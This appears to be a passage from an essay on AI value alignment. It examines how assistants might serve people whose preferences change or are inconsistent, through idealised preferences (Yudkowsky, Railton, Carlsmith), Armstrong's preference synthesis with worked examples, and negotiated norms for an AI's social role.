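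Their formula for the third constraint can also miss an AI's influence, because it compares a person's average expected preferences under the AI's policy with the average under the baseline. If we represent political views as positions on a line, a system that is equally likely to drive someone to the far left or the far right leaves the average in the middle, so its measured influence would be zero.

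Tomašev and colleagues study the problem by simulating whole populations. Each person's values are a point in a space of possible values. The values that would serve people best in current conditions are another point, which drifts over time. Learning pulls people towards these best values at rate $w$. Each person also has an assistant with a model of their values, which it updates at rate $\lambda$. The assistant pulls the person back towards that model with strength $\alpha$, and the model is always slightly out of date.

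If conditions drift at a constant speed $v$, everything ends up moving at that speed. The assistant's model then trails the person by $v/\lambda$, and so pulls them back at speed $\alpha v/\lambda$. To keep up regardless, learning has to supply a speed of $v + \alpha v/\lambda$, which means that the person trails current conditions by

$$\frac{v}{w}\left(1+\frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right).$$

An assistant whose influence equals its rate of updating ($\alpha = \lambda$) therefore doubles the person's lag. The gap between the person and the assistant's model doesn't depend on $\alpha$, so someone who judged the assistant by how well it understood them wouldn't notice the extra lag.

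Tomašev and colleagues suggest weakening the assistant's influence when a person's values are far from those that suit current conditions, and strengthening it again once the person's values have caught up. In their simulation of a sudden change in conditions, adjusting the influence this way let people move away from obsolete values that a fixed influence made them keep. The adjustment worked even better if the assistant also updated its model faster, because otherwise the old model pulled people back towards their earlier values after they had adapted.

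But to adjust its influence in this way, an assistant has to know which values suit current conditions. This is another privileged standard, and a questionable one. In a society that is becoming more cruel, the people who fail to adapt may be the best people in it. Tomašev and colleagues say they aren't prescribing ethics, and they accept that resistance is sometimes a moral necessity. In their model, the harm from strong alignment also follows from two assumptions, that an assistant's influence always pulls towards the past and that people do well only by fitting their environment. They didn't test either on real users.

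### What change leaves undefined

In each of these cases, an AI system still has something to optimise. There is a best policy for each of Bob's selves, and for each rule that maximises a total, whether the rule uses his first preferences, his last or a weighted mixture. But which policy is best depends on which self's evaluation counts. Rohin Shah's concession that changing values would doom any scheme for optimising expected utility therefore goes too far. Designers can still optimise for a changing person if they say which of the person's preferences they are using and defend the choice, though the search for that person's one true utility function may be doomed.

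An assistant can often rule out an option without weighing a person's present self against their future ones. The woman choosing between a flat and a cottage, for example, would reject a damp basement at the same price both now and in ten years. When a person's selves disagree, the ranking of their options has gaps, as the graduate's ranking of careers did when she judged them by two standards, but the assistant can still rule out any option that every self rejects.

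Irregular change makes the calculations harder but doesn't alter this. The model of Carroll and colleagues needs only the probabilities of a person's future cognitive states, which they assume are known. In practice, developers might estimate these probabilities from many people's histories, assuming that people in the same state of mind evaluate things alike and change in similar ways. If nobody can give even rough probabilities for what someone will want in twenty years, an assistant can't calculate that person's expected utilities that far ahead. It can still avoid closing off options that the person might come to want, but this can mean giving up other benefits, and how much to give up is another judgement that the person's preferences may not settle.

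## Idealised preferences, and agreed norms as an alternative

Even if people's present preferences are inconsistent, value learning could still aim at their idealised preferences, the ones they would have after correcting their mistakes and thinking things through. This is a version of the privileged rule, which treats one state of mind as the right one to serve. It answers the irregularity objection only if reflection would give a person consistent preferences, and roughly the same ones however they reflected.

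### Fred's diamond

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. A friend who knows this and hands him box A has done what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his *volition*, because Fred would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was.

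For harder questions, an AI would have to model a version of Fred who knows more, thinks faster and better, has matured in the company of other people, and is closer to the person he wishes he were. The last change deals with some of Fred's inner conflicts. Suppose he has decided to kill Steve out of hatred but says he is protecting others. He also believes hatred is never a reason to kill, and would be horrified by the plan if his hatred faded. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition.

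Under the proposal, an AI should extrapolate everyone's volition in this way and act where the volitions agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later and plainer statement, limits the AI to what most existing people, once extrapolated, would predictably want. "Coherent" therefore refers to agreement between people, but Yudkowsky also allowed for incoherence within each person. He called a volition *spread* if it is unpredictable, as when Fred has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. He called it *muddled* if it contradicts itself, as when Fred would turn down a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. When there is too much of either, the AI should leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut down safely.

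So Yudkowsky didn't assume that there is a utility function inside each person. He wrote that human psychology doesn't run on utility functions, and that choosing them as the formalism already implies some mismatch with people's decisions. He also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thought that this might not justify filling our lives with cheesecake, but would probably justify stopping people from destroying the cheesecakes we have. (Before he published the essay, he had already begun to doubt that programmers should build such rules in at the start.)

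### Ideal advisers

Philosophers had proposed similar standards for what is good for one person. In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton described Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated or that milk would make him feel worse. Railton imagined Lonnie-Plus, who has full and vivid knowledge of Lonnie's body and circumstances and makes no errors in reasoning. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to drink clear liquids, and on Railton's account this is why clear liquids are good for Lonnie.

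Michael Smith gave a related account of reasons for action in *The Moral Problem* (1994). On this account, a person has reason to do what they would want themselves to do, in their actual situation, if they were fully rational. Smith adapted an example from Gary Watson that shows why the actual situation matters. A squash player has just lost and is so angry that he would hit his opponent if he got close. A fully rational version of him wouldn't be angry and would go over to shake hands, but he would advise the angry player to leave the court.

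For Smith, full rationality includes having a coherent and unified set of desires, so someone with circular preferences hasn't finished deliberating. The ideal adviser therefore has consistent preferences by definition. This doesn't show that a real person would reach consistent preferences by thinking for long enough, or that they could reach only one coherent set of desires. Smith thought that all fully rational people would converge on the same desires, but that is a much stronger claim than saying each would be consistent.

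### What people do when they see the circle

People who think reflection removes inconsistency usually argue that we reject an inconsistency once somebody points it out. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern expected-utility theory, did this after giving the usual pair of answers to a version of the Allais problem. He rewrote the gambles as a lottery with 100 numbered tickets, saw that the two problems differed only in tickets that paid the same whichever gamble he chose, and reversed one of his answers. He reported in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) that he felt he had corrected an error.

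Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck tested this reaction in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022). They asked participants which axioms they wanted their choices to satisfy, had them choose between lotteries, and showed them where the two conflicted. Many participants wanted to follow the axioms and revised their choices to fit them. Tversky's participants were almost certain that their preferences were transitive, so at least some of them would presumably have been unhappy to see that their choices were circular. But some of the people whom Slovic and Tversky asked about the Allais problem kept the usual answers after hearing the case against them.

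Wanting to be consistent doesn't determine which preferences to change. In Joe Carlsmith's essay *On the limits of idealized values*, Francene is choosing a holiday and prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York, so she has been paying to swap tickets. Carlsmith supposes that if she thought about her losses, she would settle on New York first, San Francisco second and Los Angeles last. But her losses are equally good evidence against each of the three preferences. As with the eater's three meals, she could become consistent by reversing any one of them, and each reversal would give a different ranking. She could also decide that she likes all three cities equally.

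Her choice among these could depend merely on the order in which she thinks about them. Suppose she goes through her preferences one at a time and keeps each one unless it contradicts those she has already kept. She will always keep the first two and drop the third. If she starts with New York over San Francisco and then San Francisco over Los Angeles, she goes to New York. If she starts with San Francisco over Los Angeles and then Los Angeles over New York, she goes to San Francisco. Her information and feelings are the same in both cases, and each time she reaches a ranking she can defend.

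If her preferences differ in strength, she can avoid this by giving up the weakest one, whatever order she considers them in.

### Armstrong's synthesis

Stuart Armstrong has proposed a procedure that relies on such differences in strength. He and Mindermann had argued that behaviour alone can't reveal what someone wants, so he starts with the comparisons people make in their own heads. A *partial preference* is a comparison between two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor. Armstrong would collect these, along with how strongly the person holds each one, and combine them into one utility function. A *meta-preference*, a preference about one's own preferences, can change those strengths before the partial preferences are combined.

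*Full toy model for preference learning* applies the procedure to a badly trained robot that sorts red cubes and blue eggs into bins. The robot's answers vary in strength when the same question is worded differently, so each partial preference has an average strength and a standard deviation. The strengths are also inconsistent, because the robot's direct preference for one bin over another doesn't match the preference implied by comparing each bin with the floor. The procedure assigns a value between the two.

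A simple way to find such a compromise is to choose the utilities that come closest to all the stated strengths. If the person prefers $x$ to $y$ with strength $w_{xy}$, we minimise

$$\sum \big(u(x)-u(y)-w_{xy}\big)^2,$$

where the sum runs over all the person's partial preferences. We can try this on the eater with circular tastes. Suppose she prefers curry to pasta with strength 4, pasta to soup with strength 4, and soup to curry with strength 1. The gaps in utility around a circle always add up to zero, but her strengths add up to 9. The best fit takes 3 off each, which leaves gaps of 1, 1 and −2. Curry comes first, pasta second and soup last, and her weak preference for soup over curry gives way.

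Now suppose that she likes curry more than pasta mainly because she enjoys impressing her friends with hot food, and wishes that this didn't affect her. If we give this wish a strength of 3, it reduces her preference for curry over pasta from 4 to 1:

| | Strength | Gap in utility | Strength after her wish | Gap in utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| curry over pasta | 4 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| pasta over soup | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
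| soup over curry | 1 | −2 | 1 | −1 |

The new strengths add up to 6, so the best fit subtracts 2 from each. Pasta now comes first, ahead of curry, so an assistant should order the pasta.

Her wish changes which meal is best only if its strength is more than 1.5. It is hard to say, though, what it means for a wish about one's preferences to be three quarters as strong as a preference for curry. We can ask her how much more she likes curry than pasta, and perhaps how much she would pay for the difference, but to set the strength of the wish, someone has to decide how much a person's opinion of her tastes should count against the tastes themselves.

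Armstrong's robot has similar wishes. One is that only the bins should matter, which removes its preferences about where things are on the conveyor belt. Those preferences had produced some strange utilities, because the robot had no view on whether an egg was better on the belt or elsewhere, and the procedure had to fill the gap. Another wish is that red cubes and blue eggs should count alike, which makes the robot's preferences almost symmetrical. The robot can also wish for the procedure to give less weight to preferences that vary a lot with the wording of the question. For people, this would reduce the influence of framing without anyone having to decide which wording was right.

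The procedure still leaves some questions open. When a purple cube arrives, the robot could ignore it, treat it as a red cube of lower value, or put it in a bin between the other two. All three fit its preferences about the objects it already knows. Armstrong knows that his procedure involves arbitrary choices like these, and aims for an adequate utility function rather than the uniquely correct one. He reasons that an AI with even a rough approximation would avoid disasters that anyone would recognise, such as ending all human contact because relationships sometimes hurt.

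### Where reflection leads

The strengths of Francene's preferences may settle her choice of holiday, but reflection can also change what she cares about and how much. Carlsmith imagines a novel that turns most of its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to her. The novel contains no false statements or errors of logic, and she would be glad to have read it. She may regard it as brainwashing now and as an insight afterwards, and no further fact about the novel would show her which view is right. Even if she eventually reads every book, those she reads first may affect how she responds to the others.

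David Sobel found a similar problem for ideal advisers in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994). An adviser who compares two lives for you has to know what it is like to live each one. But part of the experience of growing up Amish is not knowing other ways of life first-hand, so an adviser who has already been a lawyer in a city can't have it. Sobel considered an adviser who forgets each life before starting the next. This adviser would still have to remember all the lives to compare them, and it isn't clear that there is one correct way to react to those memories. Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that someone with so much experience might be too different from you for their advice to have any special authority.

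Carlsmith gives an extreme example. Full information might require a brain the size of a galaxy, so he imagines himself developing into "galaxy Joe". Galaxy Joe wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors, and can't explain why in terms present Joe would understand. He warns that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Present Joe would agree if he became galaxy Joe, but he has reason to wonder whether the process would improve his values or replace them.

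Changing the ideal can also change the answer. We could idealise Francene by giving her more information, more empathy, a calmer temper or more time to think. With more empathy, she might choose the city where her lonely aunt lives, while if she were calmer, she might notice the hotel prices. On the view that Carlsmith examines, her idealised choice is what makes an answer correct, so there is no independent correct answer we could use to decide which ideal is best.

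One reply is that most reasonable ways of reflecting might eventually lead to the same result. Yudkowsky considered the possibility that different starting definitions of volition might instead lead to different stable results, and suggested that the AI could compare these to see whether one obviously stood out. Nobody has run such a process, so we can only guess how often it would succeed.

Another reply is to tolerate disagreement among a person's possible idealised selves. Carlsmith thinks that very few of his would want to eat as many bricks as they could or torture cats, so both would be real mistakes for him even if the selves disagree about much else. This is fair, but most people already object to torturing cats, so idealisation adds little there. It adds more when a person is mistaken about the facts, since almost any sensible idealisation would favour box B for Fred and clear liquids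 for Lonnie. It adds least when someone knows the facts and is still torn, as Francene is, because different idealisations are then most likely to conflict.

### Preferences about preferences

Carlsmith also considers letting people choose their own ideal. Yudkowsky's scheme does this in part, since it extrapolates people in the way they would wish. But Francene may have conflicting views about which kind of reflection to trust. Carlsmith compares this to a group that can't agree on a voting method and decides to vote on it using the best method.

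Asking which ideal she would choose after reflection doesn't settle it either, because a bad process can make her approve of it. If someone brainwashed her into wanting nothing but paperclips, she would probably be grateful, because she would now think that goal excellent. A commenter on the essay suggested taking small steps instead, with the person approving each one beforehand. This seems safer than a single jump to a vastly more intelligent mind. But the commenter admitted that each step involves a value judgement, and that different steps could shift the balance between a person's conflicting desires.

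Preferences about preferences may not deserve priority. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn can't bring himself to turn in Jim, who is escaping from slavery, and thinks worse of himself for it. If we strengthened the preferences Huck wishes he had, Jim would go back to his owner. Armstrong doesn't always give such wishes priority, but his method would need to override them in Huck's case and presumably follow them in the case of Fred's plan to kill Steve. We can tell the two cases apart because we think slavery and murder are wrong, but a procedure that used only the strength of each wish might not be able to.

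Adding a third level, of preferences about which wishes should count, may not help, because people can disagree with themselves at that level too. Carlsmith concludes that at some point a person has to choose how much authority to give their hypothetical selves, and that this choice helps to create their values. If he is right, an AI could correctly predict which city Francene would prefer after a year of thought, and she would still be free to decide that that preference doesn't matter to her.

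### The rational agent inside

In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden question the whole idea of correcting preferences. They criticise economists who treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to work out what people would have chosen without those mistakes. They say these economists in effect picture a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, which distorts the agent's consistent preferences before they become choices. They argue that psychology provides no evidence of such an agent and no account of where its preferences would come from.

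Their example is a man called Joe, who takes whichever of cake or fruit is displayed more prominently in a cafeteria. An imaginary character called SuperReasoner has all of Joe's feelings but unlimited information, attention and self-control, and never reasons badly. SuperReasoner might still want the cake more when it is right in front of him. He knows that the display affects him, but wanting the cake more because of it is no more an error in logic than feeling hungrier when you smell bread. He can use good reasoning to work out how to get what he wants, but what he wants may still depend on the display.

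This is a serious problem for anyone who claims to *discover* consistent preferences underneath the inconsistent ones. It affects Fred's case much less, because a false belief about a box is a mistake whether or not his other preferences are consistent. Armstrong can also avoid it, because he builds a utility function out of conflicting preferences and doesn't claim it already existed. But he then has to defend how he built it, including the strength he gives to each wish, and can't justify the result by saying the person really wanted it all along.

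Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, make a related complaint about "laundered" preferences, meaning preferences with the effects of bias removed. Laundering requires someone to decide what counts as full information, or which conditions make a choice unreliable. Preferences don't contain the answers, so these decisions rest on judgements about what a good human life involves. Edelman and colleagues conclude that it would be better to represent those judgements openly from the start.

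### Norms for a role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and three co-authors accept much of the case against utility functions and suggest a different target for alignment. They think it is unclear what it means to align with a person whose preferences change or differ between contexts. They also think people construct preferences from their values and reasons, so they don't want to treat preferences as the foundation of alignment. They would let an AI system learn a reward function for a narrow task in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other. For anything broader, they propose that the system should follow the norms of its social role, which everyone the role affects should negotiate and agree on.

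An assistant would then aim to be a good assistant, and a tutoring system to be a good tutor. We have some idea of what this involves because people already fill such roles. A decent travel agent who noticed that Francene kept paying for the same tickets would point it out, ask what she wanted from the holiday, and book whatever she chose. He wouldn't keep offering swaps to collect the fees. He can do this without having a utility function for Francene or deciding which of her three preferences is mistaken.

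This would be a big change from current research. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on value alignment and found that most don't define values and use preferences as a stand-in. Their sample may overstate how common this is, because they collected papers that cite four well-known works, including *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, and papers that build on such work are likely to discuss preferences.

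Edelman and colleagues would still model individual values, but in more detail. They call for *thick models of value*, which would record why someone prefers one thing to another and how their values support each other. A preference ranking that puts work before friends is the same whether the person is ambitious or pressured by an employer, but a thick model should distinguish the two cases. It should also separate lasting values from cravings and passing fashions. In one of their examples, a user asks an assistant about health, and the assistant finds out that the user hopes for energy and joy rather than the longest possible life.

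Such a model might explain some inconsistencies. An assistant that knew how the professor with the three contracts weighs prestige against salary could show her how this makes her preferences circular, and ask what a step in rank is worth to her. But she may not know, or may answer differently tomorrow. A fuller record of her reasons would then describe the conflict without resolving it. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical and have few implementations.

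### Inconsistency among the people who agree

People who negotiate norms bring their inconsistent preferences with them, and a group can add contradictions of its own. Suppose that three people are writing the norms for Alice's assistant, which she first told to refuse requests for unhealthy food and later told to order fast food. They vote on whether her first instruction still binds the assistant, whether the assistant should refuse the order if it does, and whether it should refuse the order:

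| | The first instruction binds | If it binds, refuse | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | yes | yes | yes |
| Consumer advocate | yes | no | no |
| Engineer | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each person's answers are consistent, but the majority's aren't. The majority accepts that the instruction is binding and that the assistant should refuse if it is, yet votes against refusing. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no method, including majority voting, can turn every combination of consistent individual answers into a complete and consistent set of group answers if it treats all the people alike and all the questions alike.

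The three of them could vote only on the first two questions and accept what follows, which would make the assistant refuse. Or they could vote only on the last, which would make it place the order. Either way the norm would be consistent, but it would depend on the procedure, much as Francene's destination depended on the order in which she thought about her preferences.

They could also stop voting and look for a rule that all of them can accept. Perhaps the assistant should remind Alice once of what she asked for, and then order the food if she still wants it. The doctor may accept this because Alice gets a second chance to stick to her plan, and the advocate may accept it because Alice makes the final decision. They don't have to agree on whether her earlier self has authority over her later one. Negotiators often reach agreements like this, so norms are easier to agree on than a shared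 ranking of every possible outcome.

So norms limit inconsistency without eliminating it. A committee can spend months on a conflict that an assistant would otherwise have to settle in seconds, and the people affected can read the result and object to it. The assistant also keeps the same standard when someone rephrases a question. But a written norm can stay wrong for years, and the strongest party can get its way in the negotiations and call the result agreement. Norms also don't replace preferences altogether, since a good assistant has to pay attention to what the person it is helping wants. When Alice changes her mind every week, a rule about reminders determines only how the assistant should respond to her, not whether she eats well.

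### What an assistant would then optimise

An assistant that follows norms can still optimise within a task. If Francene asks for the cheapest direct flight to New York on Friday, it can search thousands of flights and pick the one with the lowest price. The norms rule out some ways of doing this, such as booking with a stolen discount code, and the request supplies the score. Formally, the assistant chooses the action $a$ with the highest task score $g(a)$ from the set $N$ of actions that the norms permit:

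$$\max_{a \in N} g(a).$$

The score is for this booking, so it only has to make sense for flights on Friday. It doesn't have to cover how a holiday compares with a career in music, or what Francene would want after a year of reflection.

Norms are hard to apply as strict limits under uncertainty. Almost any email has a tiny chance of revealing something private, so an assistant that excluded every action with any risk of breaking a norm could hardly do anything. Someone has to set either an acceptable level of risk or a penalty to subtract from the task score in proportion to the risk. With a penalty, the assistant is maximising an expected value again, but the people who agreed on the norms now choose the weights. They can set the weights for one kind of task at a time and revise them when they turn out badly. The weights may be inconsistent across tasks, allowing more risk for a cheap flight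 than for a medical appointment that the user values equally. This inconsistency would be a serious problem in a single system that traded flights against appointments, but much less of a problem with two assistants that never have to make that trade.
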